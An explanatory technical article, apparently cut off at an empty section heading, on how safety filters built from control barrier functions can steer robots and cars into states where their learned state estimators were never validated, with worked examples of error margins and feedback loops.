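# When a safety filter steers a system into states where its state estimator was never validated

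## How does a safety filter use an estimate of the state?

A safety filter sits between a machine's controller and its motors. It checks every command before the motors receive it, and if a command would lead towards a collision or some other failure, it substitutes a similar command that would not. Researchers have built such filters for cars, drones and walking robots. Much of their appeal is that they can come with a certificate, a proof that the machine stays safe whatever commands its controller sends, as long as certain stated premises hold.

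One of those premises concerns perception. The filter's calculation uses numbers such as the machine's speed and its distance to obstacles. On a real machine, software estimates these numbers from camera images and other sensor readings. Engineers can vouch for the estimates only in the kinds of situation in which they have tested them. But the controller and the filter together determine how the machine moves, so they can steer it into situations where nobody has tested the estimates. The certificate then no longer holds, but the filter keeps operating as before.

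### The loop

In control engineering, a system's state is the set of quantities that describe it at a given moment. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review of the field, adds that the state should be enough to predict how the system will behave, and includes the robot's surroundings in the system. For a car approaching a wall, its speed and distance from the wall might be enough.

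A robot in operation seldom has direct access to its state. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) notes that robots moving among obstacles are not given the obstacles' shapes, positions and velocities, so a filter must rely on onboard perception alone. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, write a sensor's reading as y = p(x), where x is the true state. If the sensor is a camera, y is an image and p is the whole process that turns a scene into pixels, for which nobody has a formula.

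The state estimator reverses this step by computing an estimated state x̂ from the reading. Some estimators use a model of the machine's motion. A Kalman filter, for example, predicts the machine's current state and then corrects the prediction with the latest measurement. Other estimators are neural networks trained on examples to map readings to states. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, notes that both kinds can output a measure of their uncertainty, but that this measure is not reliable until someone has validated it.

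The estimation error is the estimated state minus the true state, x̂ − x. Dean and colleagues write it as e(x), a function of the state. An estimator's accuracy varies with the state, so it may be excellent at one distance from a wall and poor at another.

The nominal controller, the part that carries out the task, then takes the estimated state and outputs a command. It may be a few lines of hand-written code or a large learned policy. The safety filter receives this command, changes it if necessary and passes the result to the motors. The machine moves, the sensor takes a new reading, and the cycle repeats, often many times a second.

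The nominal controller and the filter usually use the same estimate, so the filter provides a second check on the command but not on the perception behind it. *Physical AI* warns about this kind of shared dependency, giving the example of an out-of-date estimate that causes errors in both the planner and the filter at once.

### Staying inside the safe set

To prove that a system stays safe, the designers first have to choose a function h of the state and define the safe set as all the states in which h is zero or more. The set is forward invariant if a system that starts inside it never leaves.

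A forward-invariant safe set must exclude states from which a crash is unavoidable, as well as those in which the system has already crashed. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a drone that has not hit anything but is flying at an obstacle too fast to turn away. No command can prevent the crash, so the drone's state does not belong in the safe set.

A control barrier function, or CBF, is a function h with a condition on commands that keeps the system inside. The version now in general use comes from Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*. It limits how fast h may fall:

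dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes under the command in question, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. On the boundary of the safe set, h is zero, so the right-hand side is zero and h must not decrease. Well inside the set, h is large and can decrease quickly. For h to be a CBF, each state in the safe set must have at least one command that meets the condition.

Ames and colleagues designed the condition to be loose in the interior of the safe set. Earlier work often required that h never decrease anywhere, which is safe but so restrictive that a car could not drive towards a wall even from a kilometre away.

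The simplest choice for α is linear, α(h) = γh, where γ is a positive constant, and *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) is one of many papers that use it. This choice gives a one-line proof of forward invariance. If h never falls at a rate faster than γh, then at time t it is at least h(0)·e^(−γt). This bound is never negative for a system that starts in the safe set, so the system stays there.

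The filter turns the condition into a small optimization problem, which it solves afresh in every cycle:

choose the command u that minimizes ‖u − u_nom‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

If the nominal controller's request, u_nom, meets the condition, the filter passes it through unchanged. Otherwise the filter outputs the nearest command that does meet it. For a large class of machines, dh/dt depends linearly on the command, which makes finding the nearest command a quadratic program, a type of problem that computers solve very fast. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) reports about half a millisecond per cycle for a simulated drone with twelve state variables. Some other filters simulate the future and switch to a backup controller when the simulation ends badly, but the CBF filter shows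 the logic most clearly.

The proof requires almost nothing of the nominal controller. Hsu and colleagues count this as a main advantage of safety filters in general, because one team can design the filter without knowing the task and another can design the controller without worrying about safety. A company can also replace the controller later and keep the filter.

These formulas use the true state, x. A deployed filter has only the estimate, x̂, so in the basic version engineers substitute x̂ for x and hope the difference is small. In 2023, Hsu and colleagues wrote that the methods they had reviewed commonly assume an accurate estimate is available, and that modern applications increasingly challenge this assumption. Rober and colleagues still wrote in 2026 that most existing filters assume perfect information about the state, although they also listed a growing family of filters that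 build in a margin for error.

Rober and colleagues tested the basic version on a four-legged robot that had to walk past two obstacles. The robot estimated its position from its leg movements, and in earlier test runs it had underestimated the distance it covered by up to 18%. The researchers also added a sideways error of 15 cm. With a standard CBF filter, the robot entered the forbidden zone around an obstacle in three of ten runs, because the filter computed its corrections for the estimated position rather than the actual one. With a filter that allowed for errors of this size, it stayed clear in all ten. Ten runs with a partly artificial error are weak evidence of how often such failures happen in practice.

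### A car and a wall

A deliberately simple example makes the rest easier to follow. A car drives straight towards a wall. Its distance from the wall is d, in metres, and it can set its speed v, in metres per second, to any value at once. It must stay at least 1 m away, so

h = d − 1

Driving at speed v shrinks the distance by v metres every second, so dh/dt = −v. With the straight-line choice of α and γ = 1 per second, the CBF condition becomes −v ≥ −(d − 1), or

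v ≤ d − 1

The filter outputs the smaller of d − 1 and the speed that the nominal controller requests.

Suppose the car starts 10 m away and the controller commands a constant 5 m/s. The limit at 10 m is 9 m/s, so the filter allows it. At 6 m the limit is down to 5 m/s, and from that point the filter sets the speed. The car passes the 3 m mark about 0.9 seconds later, doing 2 m/s. It passes 2 m after another 0.7 seconds, doing 1 m/s, and then keeps slowing as it approaches the 1 m line, without reaching it.

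Moon, Orosz and Fathy (2026), in *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control*, simulate nearly the same example, with an object that has to stop 2 m short of a wall and a filter gain of 3 per second. Their object also follows its original controller at first and switches to the filter's speed limit close to the boundary. They point out that choosing the speed freely is unrealistic, since real vehicles are controlled through forces or accelerations. In their second example the command is an acceleration, so speed becomes part of the state and the safe distance grows with speed. A real car would therefore need estimates of both distance and speed, while the car in this section's example needs only distance.

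So far, the filter has used the car's exact distance d from the wall. Now a neural network estimates d from camera images, and the filter's rule becomes v ≤ d̂ − 1, where d̂ is the estimate. The engineers tested the network thoroughly, but only between 3 m and 10 m from the wall. They collected the images while the car was driven by a cautious test controller that always stopped at least 3 m away.

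The safe set begins at 1 m. The filter will let the car enter the strip between 1 m and 3 m, which is safe by the definition of h, but none of the test images come from that strip.

### What the data cover

Engineers use three kinds of data to build and check an estimator. The network learns from training data, in this case images paired with true distances. Engineers then use calibration data, which they keep out of training, to set a number the system will rely on, such as the largest error the filter should allow for. They use validation data to check a claim about the finished estimator, such as that its error stays below half a metre.

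The term "validation" causes some confusion because machine-learning researchers often use it for the portion of data on which they pick a model's settings. Dean and colleagues picked settings this way for a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled balancing robot. They gathered 800 labelled images, split them at random into 80% for fitting and 20% for testing, and kept the settings with the lowest average error. A low average error on such a split is useful to know, but it doesn't show that the error stays within a limit at every state the robot may visit.

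Every such example needs a true value to compare the estimate with, so the checking happens beforehand. Rober and colleagues recorded their robot's true position with a motion-capture system, a set of cameras fixed around the room. A robot out in the world has no such measurement of its true position, so it cannot compute its own estimation error.

How the examples were collected also matters. Dean and colleagues placed theirs on a grid of positions and tilt angles to cover the range densely. The car's images came from driving, so the test controller determined the distances.

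Suppose somebody drives the car at the wall a thousand times, records its true distance every tenth of a second and draws a histogram. The histogram approximates the distribution of visited states, which is how much of its time the car spends at each distance. Under the cautious controller, the whole distribution lies between 3 m and 10 m. Under a bolder controller, with the same car and the same wall, some of it lies closer than 3 m, because the distribution depends on the whole control loop and not just on the road.

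### Shifts from outside and shifts from within

A distribution shift occurs when the data a learned component receives in use come from a different distribution than its training data. Researchers call the unfamiliar inputs out-of-distribution, but *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) acknowledges that this term has no agreed precise definition. The paper uses an imaginary delivery drone to distinguish two sources of the problem.

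In one case, the environment changes and no longer matches the training images. The drone's vision system was trained on daytime images, but the drone now has to fly at night. Fog on the car's road would be another example, as would a kind of obstacle missing from the training images.

In the other case, the drone itself is the cause. Its makers collect data while it flies slowly and conservatively, and use the data to train models of how others in the airspace react. When they then let the drone fly aggressively, it gets into different situations, and the models can become dangerously inaccurate. Sinha and colleagues call such shifts "ego-influenced". They are also called closed-loop distribution shift, which covers any change in the visited states caused by the system's own controller, filter or estimator. The drone is a thought experiment, and its models predict other agents' behaviour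 rather than the drone's state, but Sinha and colleagues add that such shifts may affect any learned component, and a state estimator is one.

Fog alters the image that the camera takes at a given distance. A bolder controller alters which distances occur, but not the image at each distance. One could tell which of the two caused bad estimates by putting the old controller back. The estimates would become good again if the cause was the new way of driving, and stay bad if it was external.

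They also differ in how easily people notice them. Developers of automated vehicles write down an operational design domain, the conditions under which their system is meant to work. Hsu and colleagues cite typical entries such as geography, time of day and road features. The list can also include fog. The car that drives closer to the wall is still in the same daylight and on the same road as in the tests, so a list of surroundings would give no reason to stop it.

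The engineers replace the cautious controller with a faster one but keep the same filter and camera network. On its first run, the car comes within 2 m of the wall. At that distance h equals 1, so the car is inside the safe set, and a filter given the true distance would let it continue at up to 1 m/s. But the filter has only the network's estimate, and no one has checked the network at distances under 3 m, so the proof may no longer cover the car.

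## What does the guarantee assume about the estimator, and can testing establish it?

Engineers usually leave a margin for error in distance estimates. If the car's network may be wrong by up to 20 cm, the filter can treat the wall as 20 cm closer than estimated. In 2020, Dean and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem, and several later designs build on it. The theorem assumes a limit on the error, but nobody has checked that the limit holds in the place the car has just driven to.

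### A filter with a margin

Suppose the network estimates 4 m and its error is at most 0.2 m. The wall is then between 3.8 m and 4.2 m away, and the filter should allow only a speed that is safe at all of those distances. Checking every possible state in every cycle is hard for a machine with many state variables, so Dean and colleagues use a stricter condition that the filter can check at the estimate alone. They call a function h that can meet this condition a measurement-robust control barrier function, or MR-CBF.

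For the machines in question, dh/dt depends linearly on the command, so it splits into two parts:

dh/dt = F(x) + G(x)·u

F is the change in h that happens whatever the command, and G is the effect of the command u. The ordinary CBF condition is F(x) + G(x)·u ≥ −α(h(x)). The measurement-robust condition replaces x with x̂ and subtracts two extra terms:

F(x̂) + G(x̂)·u − a − b‖u‖ ≥ −α(h(x̂))

where a = ε(K_F + K_α) and b = ε·K_G

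Here ε is the error margin, and the three K's are Lipschitz constants for F, α(h) and G. A Lipschitz constant is the most a function can change per unit of distance between two states.

The proof assumes that the true state is within ε of the estimate. Over that distance, F can change by at most K_F·ε, α(h) by at most K_α·ε, and the effect of the command by at most K_G·ε·‖u‖. These bounds add up to a + b‖u‖, so a command that meets the ordinary condition at the estimate with at least a + b‖u‖ to spare also meets it at the true state.

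In the car example, F is zero, because a car with a commanded speed of zero stays where it is. G is −1 at every distance, so K_G is zero too. Only α(h) = d − 1 varies, and it changes by one unit per metre. That makes a = ε and b = 0, and the speed limit becomes v ≤ d̂ − 1 − ε. With ε = 0.2,

v ≤ d̂ − 1.2

If the estimate is at most 0.2 m too high, this limit never exceeds d − 1, the limit for a filter that has the exact distance. The car leaves some space unused. It ends up 1.2 m from the wall with exact estimates and 1.4 m from it with estimates that are 0.2 m too low.

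The term with b matters when a robot has to pass a pillar. Steering left takes the robot away from the pillar if the robot is to the left of it, and into the pillar if the robot is to the right. If the estimate puts the robot on the wrong side, a hard turn is more dangerous than a gentle one, so the term grows with the size of the command.

A large margin can leave the filter with no permitted command. A car that can't reverse has this problem as soon as the estimate drops below 1.2 m, because the condition then requires a negative speed. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) points out that some systems have a CBF but no MR-CBF. Dean and colleagues say that engineers often let the filter violate the condition at a heavy penalty so that it always returns a command, but they acknowledge that this relaxed filter does not necessarily enforce safety.

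### The premises

Under the theorem, a system stays in the safe set if it starts there and its commands vary smoothly enough and always meet the measurement-robust condition. Applying the theorem requires knowing several things beforehand.

The designers must know the machine's equations of motion, which supply F and G, and the condition makes no allowance for worn tyres or wind. They also need the Lipschitz constants. For a simulated Segway, Dean and colleagues estimated these by computing slopes between neighbouring points on a grid and taking the steepest. This estimate can fall below the true constant but can't exceed it, so even this part of the margin depends on which points were sampled.

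Each sensor reading must also determine the state. Dean and colleagues assume that a given state always produces the same reading, and that no two states produce the same reading. A blank white wall that looks the same from 4 m and 5 m would violate the second assumption, as would any task that requires estimating speed from a single photograph. Fog violates the first, because the image then depends on something other than the car's distance. Dean and colleagues left noisy sensors and estimators with memory, such as the Kalman filter, to future work.

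Finally, the theorem needs an upper limit on the estimation error, which Dean and colleagues write as ε(y), where y is the sensor reading. This limit must hold for every reading that the sensor can produce anywhere in the safe set, not just along the route of one test drive. Since the certificate is supposed to cover any nominal controller, the limit has to hold wherever the filter would let the car go. That means every distance from 1 m upwards, but the engineers have data only from 3 m upwards.

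Later papers sometimes describe the margin as static. *ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2025) does so when introducing its own filter, which widens the margin during operation if the network's uncertainty rises. The early experiments did use a single number throughout, but the definition allows ε to depend on the reading, so a filter could allow 0.1 m for sharp images and 0.5 m for blurred ones. Someone would still have to work out that whole function before the machine starts.

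### Where the number comes from

In the first test of an MR-CBF on a real machine, Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021, *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*) drove a Segway towards a wall of boxes at 1 m/s and required it not to pass a line 2 m from its starting point. A camera with commercial tracking software estimated its position, and a motion-capture system recorded its true position. From these recordings, they chose ε = 0.4 as the upper limit on the error for every image the camera might take within the safe set.

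With the margin, both the real Segway and its estimated position stayed behind the line, whereas without it the real Segway crossed after 6.7 seconds while the estimate stayed behind. The filter ran 250 times a second on the Segway's own computer, so the extra terms were practical to compute. But the recordings directly support the figure of 0.4 only for the places and movements they contain. The guarantee assumes that the figure also holds in the rest of the safe set.

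More recent filters make better use of the error limit, but most still assume it is known. Rober and colleagues (2026) make this assumption and suggest that engineers obtain the limit from known properties of the estimator or from verification tools. They compared several designs on a simulated drone, with 1,000 flights for each. At a noise setting of 0.3, 17.7% of flights with a standard CBF filter ended in a violation, as did 15.7% with a recent design that includes a margin. A filter that looks for a command safe at every possible state had no violations, but 2% of its flights ran out of time. Their own two designs had neither violations nor timeouts. The choice of filter therefore matters a great deal even when the limit is correct. But the simulation drew its errors from within the assumed limit, so it did not test whether anyone could obtain a correct one. On the four-legged robot,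 the researchers set the margin to cover errors they already knew about.

Nanayakkara and colleagues try to assume less about the estimator. Their robust control barrier function (R-CBF) subtracts a term that the designers choose without knowing the size of the estimator's error. If the error is small, the system stays in the original safe set. If the error is larger, but within a limit, the system stays in a somewhat bigger set. The MR-CBF theorem provides no such fallback when the MR-CBF was designed for too small an error.

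For the car, the two designs can produce the same filter. If the R-CBF's designers choose a term of 0.2, their rule is also v ≤ d̂ − 1.2, and they can build it without any test images. But how close the car can get to the wall depends on the estimator's error. The car can get as close as 1 m if the estimate is never more than 0.2 m too high, and as close as 0.7 m if the estimate can be 0.5 m too high. Nanayakkara and colleagues acknowledge that engineers need no limit on the error to construct the filter, but do need one to work out what it guarantees.

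A mathematical proof about the network could supply the limit without relying on samples. Yun and Azizan report that the tools for this often work poorly on large, complex networks. For a camera, the proof must also cover every image from the safe set, and those images are hard to describe without a formula for the camera. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, can set a margin from held-out data, but the margin holds only with a chosen probability and only for new cases that resemble that data. For most camera-based systems, then, the evidence for the limit comes from testing.

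### How far a data point reaches

A test image taken at 5 m gives direct evidence about the error at 5 m. It is also some evidence about 5.05 m, if the view changes gradually. Dean and colleagues give a formula for how far such evidence extends. The error at a state x satisfies

‖e(x)‖ ≤ Lγ + σ/√n

where n is the number of training points within a distance γ of x, L describes how smoothly states and images vary together, and σ reflects the noise in the recorded positions.

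The formula comes from a simple estimator called Nadaraya–Watson regression, which averages the recorded positions of the training images most similar to the new one. Those images come from slightly different positions, which causes an error of up to Lγ. The recorded positions are also noisy, but averaging cancels some of the noise, so this part of the error falls with the square root of n. A larger γ includes more images, but also less relevant ones.

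If L = 1, γ = 0.1 and σ = 0.3, the limit on the error with 100 training images within 10 cm of the car's position is 0.1 + 0.03 = 0.13 m. With four images it is 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.25 m, which is more than the filter's margin of 0.2 m. Nine images would be just enough. With no images, the second term divides by zero, so the limit is infinite.

At 2 m from the wall, the car has no training images within 10 cm, or even within 90 cm. The limit there is infinite, which means that this kind of argument can't support any finite ε. The network may well still extrapolate correctly.

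Dean and colleagues also use the formula in reverse to plan data collection. From the filter's condition, they calculate how much error it can tolerate at each state while still having a permitted command, and then how many training points each neighbourhood needs. They recommend collecting more data where the filter can tolerate less error. A cautious test driver instead collects most of the data wherever that driver spends the most time.

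Dean and colleagues call the formula a simplified model. The underlying result holds with high probability at any one fixed point, and they note that extending it to every point in a region takes more work. The formula also describes an estimator that averages over neighbours, which a deep neural network does not do.

### A safe run with too large an error

In the Segway simulation by Dean and colleagues, a learned model estimated the Segway's position and tilt from images taken by a fixed virtual camera. The researchers trained the model on their grid of 800 images, with noisy labels. They set ε to 0.2 and started two runs from the same initial state, one with a standard CBF filter and one with the margin.

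The standard filter let the Segway leave the safe set, while the filter with the margin kept it inside. In the run with the margin, the largest error was 0.201, just above the limit of 0.2, so the Segway stayed safe even though the theorem's premise was false. In the run with the standard filter, the largest error was 0.183, which a margin of 0.2 would have covered.

An excess of 0.001 doesn't matter in practice, but it shows that a safe run is not evidence that the error stayed within the margin. The margin allows for the worst case, a full-sized error in the most harmful direction at the most sensitive moment. Most errors are less harmful. If the car's network estimates 5 m when the true distance is 6 m, the error is five times the margin, but the car only slows down early.

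A team could therefore record thousands of safe drives with an estimator whose error regularly exceeds ε. Those drives would be good evidence about the safety of similar drives with the same controller. To check that the error stays within ε, the team has to compare estimates with true values throughout the safe set.

### Good on average, wrong at one point

Dean and colleagues tuned their model for a low average error, and they remark that machine-learning theory often does not focus on limiting the error at every point. In *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control*, Dean and Recht (2020) use a small example to show why a low average error is not enough for a system with feedback.

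A simplified version of it has a state x that is a single number and changes in steps. The machine is unstable: without control, x grows by half at every step. The controller cancels this growth using its estimate x̂ and adds a reference r, which says where the state should go next:

next x = 1.5x + r − 1.5x̂

If the estimate is exact, the terms with 1.5 cancel, and the next state is r. Suppose engineers have studied the estimator between −1 and 1 and found it exact except at 0.5, where it outputs 0. It also outputs 0 at −1, at 1 and everywhere outside that interval, as Nadaraya–Watson regression does by convention when no training image is similar. The state starts at 0, and the references are 0.5, then 0.25, then 0 at every later step.

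| Step | Reference | State with exact estimates | State with the faulty estimator | Faulty estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.25 | 0 |

With exact estimates, the state goes to 0.5, then 0.25, and returns to 0. With the faulty estimator, the estimate at step 1 is 0 when the state is 0.5, so the controller fails to cancel the growth. The state then reaches 1, the edge of the range, where the estimate is 0 again. From then on, the controller does nothing and the state grows by half at every step without limit. Every reference was well inside the range the engineers had studied.

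The estimator's average error between −1 and 1 is exactly zero, because it is wrong only at a single point, which has no width. A slightly more realistic estimator would be wrong across a narrow band, say from 0.499 to 0.501. The band takes up a thousandth of the range, and the average error is about 0.0005, which would normally seem excellent. If the engineers test the estimator at 1,000 random points, there is a 37% chance that all of them miss the band, even though the controller with these references steers the system straight into it.

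How much damage a narrow fault does depends on the machine. With 0.5 in place of 1.5 in the formula, the state would return to 0 despite the same bad estimate. The car can also recover from a brief error. Suppose that at 2 m the network outputs 7 m for one image. The filter allows the full 5 m/s, but if the next image arrives a tenth of a second later, the car has moved only half a metre and can still stop. If the error persisted all the way from 2 m to the wall, the car could hit it. A Segway, which falls over without constant correction, is more like the example with 1.5. The certificate doesn't account for these differences, because the theorem requires the limit at every point for every machine.

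### The cost of covering every point

Under the right conditions, testing can establish a limit on the estimator's error at every point. Dean and Recht prove this for a camera-based system with known linear dynamics. Their procedure needs a second sensor during training that measures position directly but with noise. In each round, they reset the machine, pick a random target position, drive there using the second sensor, and store the camera image with the sensor's reading. After many rounds, the positions cover the region fairly evenly.

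They then show that, with high probability, the error of Nadaraya–Watson regression stays below a fixed limit for every image from the region, as long as the system remains there. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the limit has the form

γ + 1/(T^(1/4)·γ^(p/4))

where γ again sets how similar an image must be to count as a neighbour, and p is the number of state dimensions that affect the image. The proof assumes that nearby positions give similar images and that similar images come from nearby positions. Since the estimator averages over many neighbours everywhere, it can't have a hidden spike like the one in the example.

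The sampled region has to be wider than the region where the limit holds, by a factor of about 1.4 in the theorem. Otherwise, a position at the edge would have sampled neighbours on only one side. For the car, this would mean collecting images from closer than 1 m, inside the zone the filter is meant to keep it out of.

Covering every point also takes a lot of data. With the best choice of γ, the limit on the error shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(p+4)). The extra control cost from imperfect perception has the same exponent, and Dean and Recht give its rate as (σ/T)^(1/(p+4)), where σ reflects the noise of the second sensor. Halving the limit therefore takes 2^(p+4) times as much data. That is 64 times as much for a position on a plane (p = 2) and 1,024 times as much for a drone's position and orientation in space (p = 6). To reduce the limit from 0.4 m to 0.2 m, someone who starts with 800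 images would need about 51,000 in the first case and 819,000 in the second.

p counts only the variables that affect the image, not the pixels. Dean and Recht's simulated images consist of 360,000 numbers each, but p is 2 when only the position on a plane affects the image. They argue that many problems in robotics have few enough dimensions for this to be practical. The figures also describe what the proof needs, and an estimator may be accurate long before anyone can prove that it is.

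The proof does not apply to deep networks, which most current systems use. Dean and Recht expect their insights to carry over to more complex methods. Yun and Azizan wrote in 2025 that earlier work had checked these error limits mainly for classical methods such as kernel ridge regression, or for constant offsets, and not for deep networks. Rober and colleagues write that learned models can make substantial errors when someone manipulates the input. A network can therefore be very accurate on a dense set of test images and still change its output sharply between two of them.

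The theorem assumes that the system stays in the sampled region, and this assumption needs a separate argument. Dean and Recht supply one for a linear controller known in advance and a limited class of routes. They calculate how far from the centre the system would go with perfect perception, and how strongly estimation errors can push it off course. If the sampled region extends far enough beyond that distance to allow for the errors, the system never leaves it. A safety filter's certificate is broader, because it is meant to hold for controllers that have not been written yet.

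Their simulations show what happens when the condition fails. They trained a drone's estimator on 2,000 images from circular flights with radii between 35 m and 45 m. They then had the drone fly ellipses with the same controller settings as during training. The flight went well on an ellipse whose closest point to the centre was 38 m away. When that distance was 32 m, the drone entered an area with few training images, its estimation errors grew, and it left the sampled region. The estimates briefly became accurate again, but the drone did not recover.

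In a similar test with a car, the whole planned route lay within the ring of positions that the training data covered, but the car still failed. The view from a car depends on its heading as well as its position, and the training data contained only the headings of a car driving in circles. Dean and Recht had also mapped the estimator's error at 2,500 positions, but they set the heading at each one to match normal driving, which they describe as a best case. During the test, small errors turned the car away from its planned path, which changed its heading. The estimates got worse, and eventually the car left the ring.

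## How does the controller carry the system out of the validated region?

Dean and Recht's simulated car left the tested region because small estimation errors turned it to headings that its training data did not contain. A system can also leave the region when a new controller drives to places that the old one avoided, or when the filter's own braking and swerving produce unusual camera views. A policy trained together with a filter may learn to go wherever the filter allows. Theory and simulations support the idea that estimation errors build on each other, but researchers have tested only parts of the filter's own effect.

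### A new controller

Once the engineers replace the cautious controller with a faster one, the car can reach the untested strip even if everything else works correctly. Dean, Matni and colleagues point out in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2019) that any statistical guarantee based on the old controller's data has to account for this shift.

A new controller can change how often the system visits each state, which *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) calls control-based shift. This shift can lower an estimator's overall accuracy without changing its accuracy in any one state. Suppose the car's network is accurate enough for 99% of images taken beyond 3 m, but for only 60% of those taken closer. The cautious controller keeps the car beyond 3 m, so the network is accurate enough 99% of the time. If the new controller brings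 the car within 3 m a fifth of the time, overall accuracy drops to about 91%.

Scarbro and Mangal therefore estimate the probability of each perception output separately for each state, with a confidence interval for each estimate. These estimates stay valid when the controller changes, but they can't fill gaps in the data. With no test images from between 1 m and 3 m, the interval for those distances runs from 0% to 100%.

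The table also works only if the state includes everything that affects the image. If the engineers record only distance, a car braking hard at 5 m and a car cruising at 5 m count as being in the same state. But braking tips the camera forward, so their cameras capture different images.

### Errors that lead to larger errors

A controller acting on a wrong position estimate can drive a robot off its planned route. *Reactive Robot-Centric Safety for Autonomous Navigation in Constrained and Dynamic Environments* (2026) describes a robot whose position estimate suddenly jumped 16 seconds into a run. The nominal controller then commanded full speed towards a goal that was now in the wrong place. The safety filter took its distances directly from a laser scanner, so it still kept the robot from hitting a wall, but it did not stop the robot from following the misplaced goal through a doorway.

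Estimation errors can also grow as the system moves. When Rober and colleagues tested a standard filter on their four-legged robot, two of the three collisions were with the second obstacle, after the error in the estimated distance walked had had more time to build up. That error grew because the robot kept walking, not because it had reached unfamiliar surroundings. This would be a feedback loop only if the unplanned states themselves made the estimates worse.

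Dean, Matni and colleagues proved when such a loop stays under control. They considered a machine with known linear dynamics and a learned model that estimates its position from images.

The first is that closeness to the data limits the error (Lemma 3.1). Suppose the error is at most R₀ at every training point, and grows by at most S for each metre away from it, up to a radius r. Then, within that radius,

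error ≤ R₀ + S × distance from the data

To find S, the researchers collect more samples around each training point and take the steepest growth in error they observe. Because the samples can miss the steepest direction, the researchers add a margin, which depends on an assumption about how smoothly the error varies.

The second fact is that a limited error keeps the system close to the data (Lemma 4.1). Even with perfect estimates, the machine would be up to some distance D from the training states, perhaps because its new route differs from the old one. D is the planned deviation. Estimation errors push the machine further away:

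distance from the data ≤ D + Φ × largest error

Φ is the loop's sensitivity to error. If Φ is 2, errors of up to 0.1 m can displace the machine by up to 0.2 m. Φ depends on both the machine and the controller, and designers can calculate it beforehand.

Each inequality needs the other's result. Theorem 4.2 joins them by substituting the first into the second and solving for the distance:

distance from the data ≤ (D + Φ·R₀) / (1 − S·Φ)

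This only works if the resulting distance is no more than r, because nobody has established how the error grows further out. That requirement gives a limit on the sensitivity:

Φ ≤ (1 − D/r) / (S + R₀/r)

An error at one moment affects only later states, so the reasoning is not circular. If the machine starts close enough to the data, the limits carry over from each step to the next.

With S = 0.2, R₀ = 0.05 m, r = 1 m and D = 0.3 m, the sensitivity must be at most 0.7/0.25 = 2.8. The table shows how the worst-case limits change for sensitivities below and above that value. The distance in each row determines the error, which determines the distance in the next row.

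| Round | Distance limit, Φ = 2 | Error limit, Φ = 2 | Distance limit, Φ = 3 | Error limit, Φ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 m | 0.11 m | 0.30 m | 0.11 m |
| 1 | 0.52 m | 0.15 m | 0.63 m | 0.18 m |
| 2 | 0.61 m | 0.17 m | 0.83 m | 0.22 m |
| 3 | 0.64 m | 0.18 m | 0.95 m | 0.24 m |
| 4 | 0.66 m | 0.18 m | 1.02 m | unknown |

With a sensitivity of 2, the limits settle at 0.67 m for the distance and 0.18 m for the error. (Substitution gives an error limit of (S·D + R₀)/(1 − S·Φ). The paper omits the first S from this formula, which gives a looser limit of 0.58 m.) With a sensitivity of 3, the distance limit passes 1 m in the fourth round. The formula would put its final value at 1.125 m, but this is outside the radius, so the proof no longer applies.

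The machine may still avoid a crash when the proof no longer holds. These limits are worst-case, and the actual errors may be smaller or partly cancel out. The error may also keep growing slowly beyond 1 m, in which case the machine would be fine even without a proof.

The condition also permits less sensitivity when the planned route deviates further. If the planned deviation doubles to 0.6 m, the permitted sensitivity falls from 2.8 to 1.6. Designers can make a controller less sensitive by having it react less strongly to each estimate, but it may then follow its route less closely. Dean, Matni and colleagues show that designers cannot make both the sensitivity and the tracking error as small as they like.

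The theorem applies to a linear controller. A safety filter that sometimes overrides the controller makes the loop nonlinear, so a sensitivity calculated for the controller alone doesn't apply to the controller and filter together.

### Could the condition be looser?

Conditions of this kind are often stricter than necessary, but Dean, Matni and colleagues found a class of cases in which theirs cannot be relaxed (Proposition 4.4).

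In these cases the task is to return the machine to the origin, a fixed point where the estimator is exact. D and R₀ are then zero, and stability depends on keeping the sensitivity Φ below 1/S, which is 5 when S = 0.2. If Φ reaches 5, being 1 m from the origin can cause an error of 0.2 m, and that error can hold the machine 1 m from the origin, so it may never return.

The proposition covers systems in which a constant error does the most harm. For each such system, Dean, Matni and colleagues construct an error function with slope S that prevents the system from settling at the origin unless the sensitivity is below 1/S. In their example, the controller sets the acceleration of an object moving along a line. The estimator understates the object's distance from the origin by a fixed fraction and gets its speed wrong by the same amount.

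So no weaker condition on S and Φ alone could guarantee stability for these systems. But the result concerns the worst error function with a given slope, and most estimators with that slope would do less harm.

### The loop in simulation

The same researchers tested their theory on synthetic images of a blurry white circle on a black background and on dashboard camera images from CARLA, a driving simulator. In both cases, the task was to follow a repeating route, and the training runs used a controller with access to the exact state.

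The experiments estimated position from images in three ways. The white-circle experiment used a linear model. The CARLA experiments used either a small neural network trained on about 30,000 images or a visual odometry system that compared each new image with about 200 reference images. In all three, the error grew with distance from the training data, roughly as the theory assumes.

In tests of 200 runs per controller, the standard controllers drove the system away from the training data, and both perception and control failed. The controllers designed with the sensitivity condition kept the system near the data, even with visual odometry, which can violate the smoothness assumption when it fails to match two images.

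One standard design already allowed for worst-case errors but assumed the same maximum error everywhere. A safety filter with a fixed margin makes the same assumption.

The published results are medians and quartiles of the distance from the route, so they don't show how many runs failed. The experiments also didn't use a safety filter. Dean and Recht's simulations a year later showed a similar pattern with a drone and a car, which makes it less likely that the result depended on one set-up.

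### The filter's own interventions

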